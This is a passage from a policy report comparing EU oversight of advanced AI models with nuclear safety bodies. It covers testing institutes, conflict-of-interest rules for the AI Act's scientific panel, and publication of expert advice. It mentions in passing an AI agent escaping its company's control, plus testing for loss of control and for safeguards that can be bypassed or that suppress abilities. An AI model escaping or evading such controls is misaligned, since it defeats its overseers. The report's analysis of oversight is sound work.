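The Commission also buys testing from contractors. In May 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical support in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It divided the work into six lots covering subjects such as cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical and biological attacks. This is less than a fifth of GRS's 2025 revenue.

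In November 2026 the French consulting company Capgemini was preparing to lead a consortium on AI safety and cyber risk assessment for the EU. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits of highly capable models before companies deploy them in the EU. Providers would then have to wait for an expert's judgement before release, as reactor companies do.

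Through a contract, the AI Office can quickly get specialists it can't recruit. But the Commission has to choose the topics in advance, and when the money runs out the contractor's staff may leave for other clients, taking their experience with them. Those clients could include AI companies, which is one reason the Commission needs rules on evaluators' independence. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

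### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does work much closer to a TSO's daily work. The British government founded it in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and it employs its own researchers. It began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. That is also more than twice GRS's annual income, though the £100 million was start-up funding, not an annual budget.

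The institute used its money and relative freedom from civil service procedures to recruit quickly. Within three months, its staff had over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. At least two people have since moved from the AI Office to the institute. People who helped build the companies' models know where to look for weaknesses, but may also share the companies' assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for.

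Even this institute contracts out some of its work. It paid £400,000 for a set of automated tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, according to a contract notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. In 2025 it took on an outside partner to research and evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). A TSO can also use contractors, provided its own staff understand the subject well enough to judge the work.

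The American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute and hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later that year. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies.

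| | Nuclear TSO | EU AI Office safety unit | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent specialists | Yes | Yes, 38 in July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Own tests or calculations | Yes | Has the power to run them | Yes | Yes |
| Access to companies' information | Usually through the regulator's powers | Legal right since August 2026 | By agreement when founded | By agreement when founded |
| Relation to a regulator | Analyses cases for it | Part of it | Part of a government department | Part of a standards agency |

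The two institutes had no legal right of access when governments set them up, so a company that disliked their questions could stop cooperating. There is also no regulator that has to base a decision on their results. When Bel V finds a weakness in a reactor's safety case, FANC can order the operator to deal with it. If the British institute finds a weakness in a model, it can tell the company and the government, but it can't order a change.

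Yet voluntary access can be better than a legal right because it can come earlier. The British institute gets to test new models early, and it tested Mythos, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. The AI Office can compel a provider to open a model to testers, but the AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so a company could dispute the Office's right to do so at that stage. A warning is most useful before release, when the company can still change the model without recalling anything.

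The AI Office might therefore benefit from the British institute's results. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines which functions the two bodies share and how closely they should work together, with options ranging from full collaboration to separation. Sharing test methods seems easy to justify, but sharing results about a named model is riskier because the AI Office's findings can lead to a fine. A company that expected the AI Office to see its voluntary test results might stop volunteering, which would leave the British institute with less information and give the AI Office nothing.

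### Proposals for more independent testing

In a November letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argued that the law's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing use and evaluation results, much as a TSO verifies a nuclear operator's calculations. According to Uuk's summary, the letter leaves open whether this capacity should belong in the AI Office or in a separate organisation.

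Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have instead asked the Commission to enlarge the existing team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That team would be larger than Bel V, but its members would still answer to the regulator's managers.

Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena notes. The NRC similarly has resident inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear plants. Teams on site could learn of an escaped AI agent long before the company disclosed it publicly. But they would need somewhere to send difficult technical questions, so placing them inside companies would increase the need for a strong testing organisation elsewhere.

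The main practical objection to a TSO for AI is that specialists and computing power are scarce. Computing power is probably the smaller obstacle, because running a model to test it is much cheaper than training one. If a thorough test of hacking ability took 10,000 attempts, each using 2 million tokens at €10 per million, the computing would cost €200,000. The Commission can also require the provider to supply enough capacity for the tests. A TSO would still want its own machines for some work, such as retraining a model to reveal abilities that its safeguards suppress.

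The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. The AI Office struggled for more than a year to fill two senior posts, and a new technical support organisation (TSO) would compete with it for the same people. Splitting 38 people between the regulator and a TSO would weaken both. Like a nuclear regulator, the AI Office would have to keep enough experts of its own to know what to ask the TSO for.

A TSO for AI would also get less lasting value from its tools. GRS can use and improve an accident code for decades because the physics of reactors doesn't change. AI developers can make a test obsolete in a few months by releasing a model that passes it easily. This weakens the case for building a large library of tests, but not the case for permanent staff, because someone has to notice when a test stops working and write a new one. People who have tested several generations of models should do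 this faster.

The EU could begin with a smaller unit in the Joint Research Centre, which already tests models, supports nuclear regulators and is outside the department that runs the AI Office. The unit could share methods and specialists with institutes in other countries, as the members of ETSON do for nuclear safety. This autumn, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. But if every institute learned its methods from the same few AI companies, their agreement on a test result would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

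## How experts are chosen and industry ties are handled

Many AI experts have ties to industry, so the European Commission had to decide which ties would disqualify someone from its scientific panel. Its rules forbid jobs and some contracts with AI providers. Officials judge other ties, such as shares and research grants, from a form that each applicant fills in.

### The rules for the scientific panel

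The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) repeats the three conditions for panel membership in Article 68(2) of the AI Act. An expert must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Under Article 68(4), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, members must also "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their tasks. Each must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts.

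Under Article 3 of its implementing regulation, the European Commission selects panel members through an open call. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It can leave a country out if no applicant qualifies or if the quota would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. Qualified applicants who don't get a seat go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members it dismisses.

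Article 4 sets no limit on how often the Commission can renew a member's two-year term, but Article 5 limits the Chair to two terms.

The main rule on industry ties, in Article 10, is that during their term members may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". It isn't clear whether the final clause limits the ban to contracts that could affect a member's judgement. The call for applications omitted that clause and prohibited any contract with a provider, starting on the day of application.

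Taken literally, the call's version would exclude almost everyone who works on AI. Anyone who pays €20 a month for a chatbot has a contract with its provider. A university that releases its own AI model may count as a provider, and its professors would then be employees of a provider. The narrower reading of Article 10 is more sensible, but officials would have to decide which contracts matter.

The Commission's draft of the regulation would have banned "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The adopted text contains neither phrase, so a member can own shares in an AI company without breaking any express rule, as long as they declare them.

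### The declaration of interests

The form covers ties to any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including nonprofits and public bodies.

| Subject | Period | What applicants must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and advice | Past five years | Employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation |
| Decision-making | Past five years | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body |
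| Research support | Past five years | Grants, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the applicant or their research institution |
| Investments | Current | More than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5 percent of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Current | Rights that the panel's work might affect |
| Public positions | Past five years | Expert testimony for an organisation, or a post in which they represented interests or defended an opinion |
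| Close family | Not specified | Interests of a spouse, child or parent that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence |

A last question covers anything else that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence.

The form covers the kinds of tie thoroughly but not their size. The table for research support has columns for dates, the organisation and a description, but none for the amount, so a reader may not learn whether a grant was worth €5,000 or €5 million. The threshold for investments applies to each company separately, so an applicant with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies has nothing to list under that heading, although the last question might still cover the €90,000 total.

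The Commission's officials decide whether a declared interest counts as a conflict, based on whether it might compromise the person's independence or others might reasonably think so. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. An alert is harder to pass when members are kept out of the vote, because the 31 votes it needs must then come from fewer people.

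The Commission publishes the declarations of the members it appoints, but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results. There is some reason for this, since the forms can include relatives' interests. But a journalist who searches the web for a member's name won't find the declaration.

### Three hard cases

The three people in these examples are fictional, but their circumstances are common in AI research.

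Article 10 probably wouldn't exclude an engineer who left an AI company in 2024 and still owns €400,000 of its shares. She is no longer an employee, and ordinary shares probably don't amount to a "contractual relationship". Stock options might, since she would hold them under an agreement with the company. She must declare the job and the shares, and the Commission could then keep her out of votes on her former employer. It should also keep her away from less formal work, such as suggesting questions for the AI Office to put to companies.

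The engineer would still have an interest in decisions about competitors, because her shares could rise if the AI Office made a rival withdraw a model. Selling the shares would remove that interest. The call doesn't list a sale among the Commission's remedies, but officials could presumably refuse to appoint her until she sold.

If a provider gives a professor's laboratory €500,000, the contract is normally between the provider and the university, so on a literal reading the professor has no contract with a provider. He would have one if the provider paid him €2,000 directly for a lecture. The rule may therefore cover the lecture fee but not the grant, even though losing the grant would hurt him far more. The declaration form covers both. A sensible official would keep him out of any task about that provider, and probably out of tasks about its main competitors.

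The third candidate directs a company that sells safety tests to AI providers and gets 60 percent of its revenue from two of them. Again, the contracts belong to her company rather than to her. Admitting her on that ground would defeat the purpose of the rule, because she depends on those two clients at least as much as an employee would. The Commission could reject her under Article 68(2), which requires "independence from any provider".

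But her knowledge would be very useful to the panel, because she has tested several companies' unreleased models, which few academics have done. The Commission could let her work on general testing methods if she first gave up her part in the client contracts, though as a director she might have to leave the company to do so. A nonprofit that tests models for free has a milder form of the same problem, since it needs the providers' goodwill to get early access.

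### The members appointed in June 2026

The European Commission's list of 60 members includes 49 nationals of EU countries, Iceland and Norway, one more than the minimum of 48. All 29 of these countries have at least one member. The other 11 members come from elsewhere, including two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Swiss member is also among the 11 because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, have reached the limit of three members each.

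The Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in a single file. Some members' ties to AI companies also appear in public biographies elsewhere. Miles Brundage led two policy teams at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from the American think tank CNAS. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who, he says, want more accountability (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

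Neither fact puts him in breach of Article 10, because he no longer works for OpenAI and a donation from a company's employee is not a contract with the company. He also knows how a leading developer makes decisions, which is experience a regulator lacks. But the form covers a five-year period because people may keep loyalties or grudges after they leave a job. His institute also has a public position on audits, and the AI Office may want the panel's advice on that subject.

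### Whether the Commission can manage conflicts

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to reject anyone with a conflict of interest. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts as the Act requires. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who holds that conflicts must be eliminated because nobody can manage them. Experts with conflicts could instead join the Advisory Forum, where industry has seats.

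ICCL later asked the Commission to write this into the regulation, so that a conflict in an applicant's declaration would make them ineligible. It also noticed an inconsistency in the draft. If every member had to be free of conflicts, the Commission would have no "possible conflicts" to consider when it chose a rapporteur. The Commission removed the inconsistency by dropping the stricter condition.

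Kai Zenner (2025) took nearly the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He runs the office of a member of the European Parliament but was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that the best people in AI often have industry contacts through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He thought this acceptable if a "decent number" of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He especially wanted independent evaluators and researchers in their twenties and thirties, and did not want "a panel of retirees".

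They disagree partly about how many suitable experts have no industry ties. ICCL assured the Commission it would easily find them, since public money funds the best academics. But its letter also quotes an American official, Jonathan Kanter, who thought it was increasingly rare in some fields to meet a truly neutral academic expert. If AI is one of those fields, finding 60 would not be easy. Zenner reported that hundreds of people had applied, but neither he nor ICCL estimated how many had both recent knowledge of leading models and no company ties.

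Zenner's idea of a balanced group works better for votes than for the panel's other work, because three people will do most of that work on each task. If 15 of the 60 members had industry ties and the Commission chose a rapporteur and two contributors at random, there would be about a 59 percent chance that at least one of the three had such ties (1 − 45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58). The Commission doesn't choose at random and has to consider conflicts, but the 45 members without ties give little protection if a member with a conflict writes the opinion.

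He also objected to the national quotas, which member states had pressed the Commission to include. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for this work, and urged the Commission to use its power to make exceptions. The Commission left out only Liechtenstein. It had more candidates to choose from than he feared, because the quotas apply to nationality rather than workplace. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanian members, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS (2026)). Outsiders can't tell how many stronger applicants the quotas excluded, because the Commission only has to publish the names of those it appoints.

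The Commission's treatment of another adviser is some evidence of how it manages conflicts of interest. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in June that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament had questioned the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as envoy for industrial AI. Four campaign groups also wrote to the Commission, citing his position at Siemens and his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

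The Commission planned to manage the conflict by having Snabe suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). But three months later the campaign groups still had no reply to their letter. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply (MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026)). The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page from November, covers the alleged conflict itself.

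An envoy who promotes industrial AI needs industry contacts more than a panel member does, and different rules apply to the two roles. Still, the episode suggests that the Commission is willing to appoint people with substantial interests and rely on restrictions to manage them. The Commission was also slow to answer when outsiders asked whether those restrictions were enough.

### How a company could use an expert's conflict in court

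ICCL warned that AI providers would challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It had in mind a March 2024 judgment, *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, about Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise them. After the EMA gave a negative opinion on the medicine Hopveus, its developer, D & A Pharma, asked the agency to reconsider. The agency's committee consulted a group of outside experts and gave a second negative opinion, and the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. The company complained that an expert in the group had been the principal investigator (lead researcher) in a clinical trial of a rival product. *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment* (2024), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces parts of the EU Court of Justice's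 ruling.

The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2022. It found that the experts had no conflict under the agency's own policy on competing interests, and that the policy was enough to ensure impartiality. On appeal, the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the Commission's refusal. *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024) explains that the court found a member of the expert group did have a conflict, which undermined the whole procedure. The court also found that the agency should have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry instead of a specially assembled one.

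The judgment rests on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes having one's affairs handled impartially. Subjective impartiality means that nobody is actually biased, while objective impartiality means that the institution must also rule out reasonable doubts about bias. A company therefore doesn't have to prove that an expert was prejudiced against it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) adds that one member's overlapping roles can compromise the impartiality of an entire committee, however that member behaved.

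An AI provider could use the same argument. Suppose the Commission orders a company to restrict a model after taking advice from a rapporteur and two contributors. The company learns from the published declarations that a competitor gave €300,000 to one contributor's laboratory two years earlier. The Commission replies that the contributor never had a contract with the competitor and so complied with Article 10. That may not be enough, since the medicines agency also relied on its own policy, and the Court held that the agency must interpret such a policy in line with the Charter.

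The Commission might still win, because the AI Office could run its own tests and base the order on those, whereas the agency's opinion led directly to the refusal of Hopveus. A conflict of interest would probably matter less in a qualified alert than in advice on the final measures, because an alert only starts the AI Office's evaluation. But a conflict might still undermine an alert that had a large majority. If 45 members voted in favour, the alert would pass easily without the member who had the conflict, but that member might have written it and persuaded the others.

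The ruling protects companies better than it protects the public. A provider has good reason to sue if an expert with ties to a rival advised against it, but not if an expert's ties made the advice too lenient. A civil-society group might want to challenge lenient advice, but it would struggle to bring the case because the EU courts normally require a decision to affect the claimant directly and individually. The Commission therefore can't rely on lawsuits to reveal conflicts that favour the company under review, and has to look for them itself.

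The judgment affected the medicines agency within days. Its neurology advisers had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling, to discuss the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. The agency annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the drug's approval process (Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024)). If the AI Office had to discard advice, a dangerous model could stay on the market while the office found new experts.

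In an earlier case about the drug company Pharma Mar, the Court said the agency must reconcile impartiality with the public interest in the best possible scientific advice, according to IEU Monitoring. But in the Hopveus case, it held that the agency's broad discretion does not excuse it from respecting the Charter.

This weakens Zenner's argument when the panel advises on a particular company, since a balanced group is no defence if one adviser on the task has a conflict. But it doesn't require the Commission to go as far as ICCL wanted. The Commission can keep an expert with industry ties on the panel for general work, such as designing tests, and choose someone else when the subject is a competitor or a funder.

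### How the ACRS deals with industry ties

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has long included people from industry. Rogers McCullough, who came from the chemical company Monsanto, chaired it during the dispute over the Fermi reactor and sent the letter that questioned whether the reactor would be safe. More recently, Matthew Sunseri joined after running the company that operates the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. Other recent members have included Joy Rempe, from Idaho National Laboratory, and Ronald Ballinger, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

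American law mostly deals with members' interests case by case. Members are part-time federal employees, so section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids them to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. The official who appoints a member can waive this by certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The NRC has also warned in notices seeking candidates that a new member may have to sell securities or give up certain contracts or grants.

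Under the American rules, a former plant manager can advise on most reactors and step aside when the committee reviews one that would affect his finances. The EU's rule on contracts is stricter, since a consultant to one AI provider may have to leave the panel altogether. The American rules are stricter about financial interests such as shares, because a member who takes part despite having one may commit a crime, while the most severe penalty mentioned in the EU regulation is dismissal.

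Under the American approach, a small committee may lose its only specialist in a subject when a member steps aside. The EU panel is much larger, so the Commission has a better chance of finding a substitute without the same tie.

The ACRS can also use retired experts more easily. An engineer who left a reactor company five years ago still understands most of what its reactors do and may have no remaining financial interest in them, whereas a researcher who left an AI company five years ago left before ChatGPT was released. Zenner's objection to retirees was largely right for AI, so the EU can't solve its problem by waiting for people's ties to expire.

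### Bias without company money

Article 10 covers only ties to providers, but a member's funders may have interests of their own even if they have never trained a model. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had also financed the AI companies it assessed. The same could happen in the EU, because a few wealthy donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. Applicants must declare grants from nonprofits with an interest in the field, but they don't have to find out what else the donor has invested in, and many probably couldn't.

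Experts can also share an outlook. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 members, including the Chair, belong or have belonged to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS (2026)). People who have worked together for years may agree too readily about which dangers deserve attention, although colleagues often disagree and good centres produce more than their share of experts. A panel could spend most of its time on loss of control and little on discrimination, or the reverse, even if no member had a financial interest in the choice.

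Zenner's remedy suits this problem better than ICCL's. It makes more sense to appoint experts who disagree, with at least one sceptic on each task, because excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave a panel of people who hadn't thought much about AI. A provider might still argue in court that a member who had publicly called for a ban on its models could not be impartial. The Commission should take that argument seriously if the member's work concerned that provider, though a general view about AI risk seems much less like a conflict of interest than a grant from the provider's rival.

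The members' ties to the regulator are the hardest to remove. The Commission selects them, pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office also helps run the secretariat that checks for conflicts of interest. One member, Alessandro Abate, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Article 68(4) forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including officials and companies. But an expert who hopes to be reappointed may guess what officials want without being instructed.

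The Commission can also dismiss members who resign or no longer meet the rules on independence, confidentiality and professional secrecy, under Article 4 of its regulation. The call for applications adds members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's deliberations. That is a reasonable ground for removing someone who never attends, but officials could also use it against someone whose objections slowed the panel down. The regulation gives neither the Chair nor the other members a say in a dismissal.

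The NRC's commissioners also appoint and reappoint their own advisers, but ACRS members serve four-year terms, twice as long as those of the EU panel. Limiting EU panel members to a single term of five or six years would remove the hope of reappointment. However, the panel would lose experienced people, and members who joined with up-to-date knowledge of AI might no longer have it by the end of their term. A smaller change would be to keep the two-year terms but require the European Commission to publish its reasons when it refuses to renew a member who wants to stay.

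## Whether advice is published and must be answered

Officials at the regulator may be the only people who read its experts' advice. A rule can require the regulator to publish the advice, reply to it in writing, or both. Publication lets outsiders compare the advice with the decision, and the experts learn from a written reply which points the regulator accepted and why it rejected the others.

Outsiders learn the views of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) mostly from its letters. At a July 2026 meeting, the ACRS said that it "speaks only through its published letter reports" and that members' comments are only personal opinions. The committee reports to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but it sends some letters to the executive director for operations, who runs the staff. If the staff's answer doesn't satisfy the members, they can write to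 the commissioners, as they did in a dispute about computer security.

### A dispute over one-way connections

A nuclear plant's most important computers can shut down the reactor or start its emergency cooling. They also send data to less important systems, some of which may connect to the internet. If data can also travel back, a hacker who breaks into a less important system might reach the computers that protect the reactor. A hardware device that can only send data removes that route, while software that blocks incoming data may have flaws.

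In a letter dated 23 November 2020, the committee recommended that the NRC's guidance on digital safety systems call for such devices. It sent the letter to the executive director, Margaret Doane, according to the ACRS's *Summary Report* (2021). The staff replied on 18 December, and a public NRC table, *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*, lists that date beside the letter. They rejected the recommendation because, in their view, guidance for staff reviewers could not impose a specific design.

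The members wrote again on 31 March 2021, this time to the NRC's chairman, Christopher Hanson. The ACRS's *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021) asked the commissioners to direct the staff to require one-way hardware. The members denied that they were imposing a design, since companies could choose their own devices. They also argued that the NRC looked at cyber security too late, when a company might already have designed its plant's whole computer network. They mentioned a hacker who had entered a Florida city's water system that February and raised the level of lye to more than 100 times the normal amount before an operator corrected it.

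Two weeks later, Hanson ordered a review. Sampson (2021), in *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)*, reported that a team of six NRC employees had found no gap in the regulations. Every operating plant had already committed to a one-way device between its protected networks and the outside world, and a compulsory device might not suit future remotely operated reactors. But the team recommended changing three guidance documents so that designers would think about cyber security earlier.

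Sampson calls the review independent, but half of its team came from the two offices whose approach the committee was criticising, and the team reported to those offices' directors. Readers can work this out because the memorandum, which the NRC released that August, names the team (the NRC's *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications* (2021)).

The dispute ended in a compromise. In December 2022, the committee reviewed a draft of one of the three documents and recommended that it mention one-way hardware as an approach the staff would accept. The staff added this and adopted the letter's other recommendations, according to the NRC's *Staff Response to ACRS Letter, Dated December 21, 2022* (2023). Nearly 27 months after its first letter, the committee got an example in a guide instead of the requirement it had wanted. Someone who read only the last reply would think the NRC had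 accepted all of the committee's advice.

### Point-by-point replies and separate comments

The staff's replies can be very detailed. In November 2022, the committee sent Hanson its fifth letter on Part 53, a draft set of rules for licensing new kinds of reactor, according to the ACRS's *Final Letter on Draft 10 CFR Part 53 Rulemaking Language*. In the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), the staff took twelve pages to answer three main recommendations and ten further comments, and copied the answer to all five commissioners.

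The staff agreed to write more guidance on safety features that work without an operator. They refused to approve individual operators at certain plants before those operators started work, because a general licence would cover anyone who met its conditions. They also refused to let experience replace an engineering degree for one role. The committee wanted the rule to state explicitly that a human would always oversee an operating reactor. The staff replied that other requirements already ensured this, so they seemed to agree with the aim, but they did not promise to add the statement.

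These replies allow readers to count how often the NRC accepts advice, but the count depends on what the committee treats as a recommendation. Bowen and colleagues cite the ACRS's own figures for fiscal year 2023, which show that the NRC had fully implemented, or intended to fully implement, about 85 percent of the committee's recommendations and had partly implemented the rest. By that count the NRC rejected none, although it clearly refused some advice in its Part 53 reply the same fiscal year. The committee presumably left some of its comments out or counted them as partly accepted.

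Members can attach separate comments to a letter, but these are not always dissents. George Apostolakis began his comments in a letter about research on digital systems by agreeing with the committee's conclusion (ACRS, 2004). The 2021 letter to Hanson has no added comments, so readers can at least tell that no member disagreed strongly enough to write separately.

### When the NRC has to reply

The NRC must formally reply to one kind of advice from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Since 1981, the committee has been able to recommend that the commissioners start writing a new rule. The commissioners must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons if they decline or postpone the rulemaking, according to the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The NRC must put both the recommendation and the answer on its website.

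That rule does not cover the committee's other letters. Bowen and colleagues report that the staff publish a response when a letter recommends action, but the public record isn't always complete. By 17 November 2025, the NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* listed eleven letters but only two replies. One letter was a day old, and others may not have needed an answer. But the table listed no reply to a letter sent eight weeks earlier, in September, which advised the staff on cracking in steam generator tubes at Palisades, a Michigan plant whose owner wanted to restart it. The staff may have replied without anyone updating the table.

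The committee can also decide that it doesn't need a reply. In July 2026 it commented on a major revision of the NRC's licensing rules (the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026)). The members pointed out, for example, that draft guidance did not make clear whether designers had to consider a surge of power in a reactor that failed to shut down. They ended their letter with "We are not requesting a response to this letter." They had discussed these subjects with the staff in closed meetings over the previous six months, so they may already have known what the staff thought. Outsiders can read the committee's advice but not what the staff said in those meetings.

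A duty to reply also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider. In November 1999, Jackson, an NRC employee, asked colleagues to help answer an ACRS letter that was five days old (*Green ticket*, 1999). Jackson told them that at "this late date" they did not have the luxury of adding new items to their analyses, but that they still needed to address the committee's suggestions. The staff had already decided not to extend the analysis, and the reply would explain to the members what was feasible.

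Members who find an answer inadequate can write back, and the answer at least gives them specific reasons to dispute. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the ACRS reviewed the staff's reply to its recommendations and issued its *Response to February 27, 2012 Letter* (2012) about two weeks later.

### Publishing an opinion before the decision

The French TSO, IRSN, came under a legal duty to publish its opinions much later than the ACRS did. An energy law of August 2015 required it to make public the opinions that the regulator, ASN, and other public authorities had requested. IRSN could publish an opinion before ASN had made its decision, so people could know what the experts thought while ASN was still free to disagree. (The rules changed after the two bodies merged.)

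The fictional reactor in the section on TSOs shows why the timing of publication matters. The TSO first calculated that the fuel could reach 1,220 °C, above the limit of 1,200 °C. If it published this in March and the regulator decided in June, people living near the plant would have three months to ask questions, and the regulator would find it hard to approve the reactor without explaining why the figure no longer worried it. But many people might remember only that figure, even though the operator later showed that cooling water would arrive sooner, which reduced it to 1,164 °C.

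Publishing the opinion and the decision together in June would have let the regulator explain both figures at once, but nobody outside could have pointed out a mistake in time to affect the decision. Publishing the opinion early is probably better when the regulator is likely to take months, provided the experts state clearly what evidence could change their conclusion. The French timing was not unusual, since the ACRS's licensing letters also come before the final decision.

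### What the EU must publish

Under Article 12 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the scientific panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", unless publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The article does not tie publication to the timing of the AI Office's decision, so an opinion could appear before or after it.

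Article 12 does not specify who decides on an exception. The secretariat publishes the opinions, so it presumably decides. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, so the office that receives the advice can influence whether the public sees it. The regulation doesn't require the secretariat to consult the experts who wrote the opinion, to give reasons or to announce that it has withheld anything. A journalist could request an opinion under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but would find this difficult without knowing that the opinion exists.

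The exception for strategic interests is the vaguest. Suppose the panel concluded that a leading European company's model had weaker safeguards than its American rivals' models. Publishing that conclusion might hurt a company the EU wants to succeed, and an official could call protecting it a strategic interest. That would be a poor reason to withhold a safety finding, but no definition in the regulation rules it out.

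It is also unclear whether the secretariat may withhold a whole opinion because of one sensitive passage. The panel could put confidential material in a separate annex, which would give the secretariat little reason to withhold the main text.

It is less clear whether Article 12 covers qualified alerts. It applies to opinions and recommendations in tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, which include alerting the AI Office. But the implementing regulation elsewhere mentions Article 68(3) separately from Article 90, the article on alerts, and an alert is a warning, not obviously an "opinion" or a "recommendation". The secretariat would probably conclude that it didn't have to publish alerts. However, the panel may hold hearings to gather evidence for an alert, and the Commission must publish the hearings' participants and conclusions, which could reveal that an alert was coming.

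The regulation does not mention dissenting opinions. Members may not disclose confidential information, but the text does not expressly forbid them from criticising an opinion using public facts. Suppose the panel concludes that a model's safeguards are adequate, and one member disagrees because she got around them using an ordinary customer account. She could probably publish her own tests. If her doubts came from the provider's internal records, which she had read as a contributor, she would have to keep quiet or risk dismissal. In either case she has no right to have her view published with the panel's, so a reader of the opinion might assume that everyone agreed.

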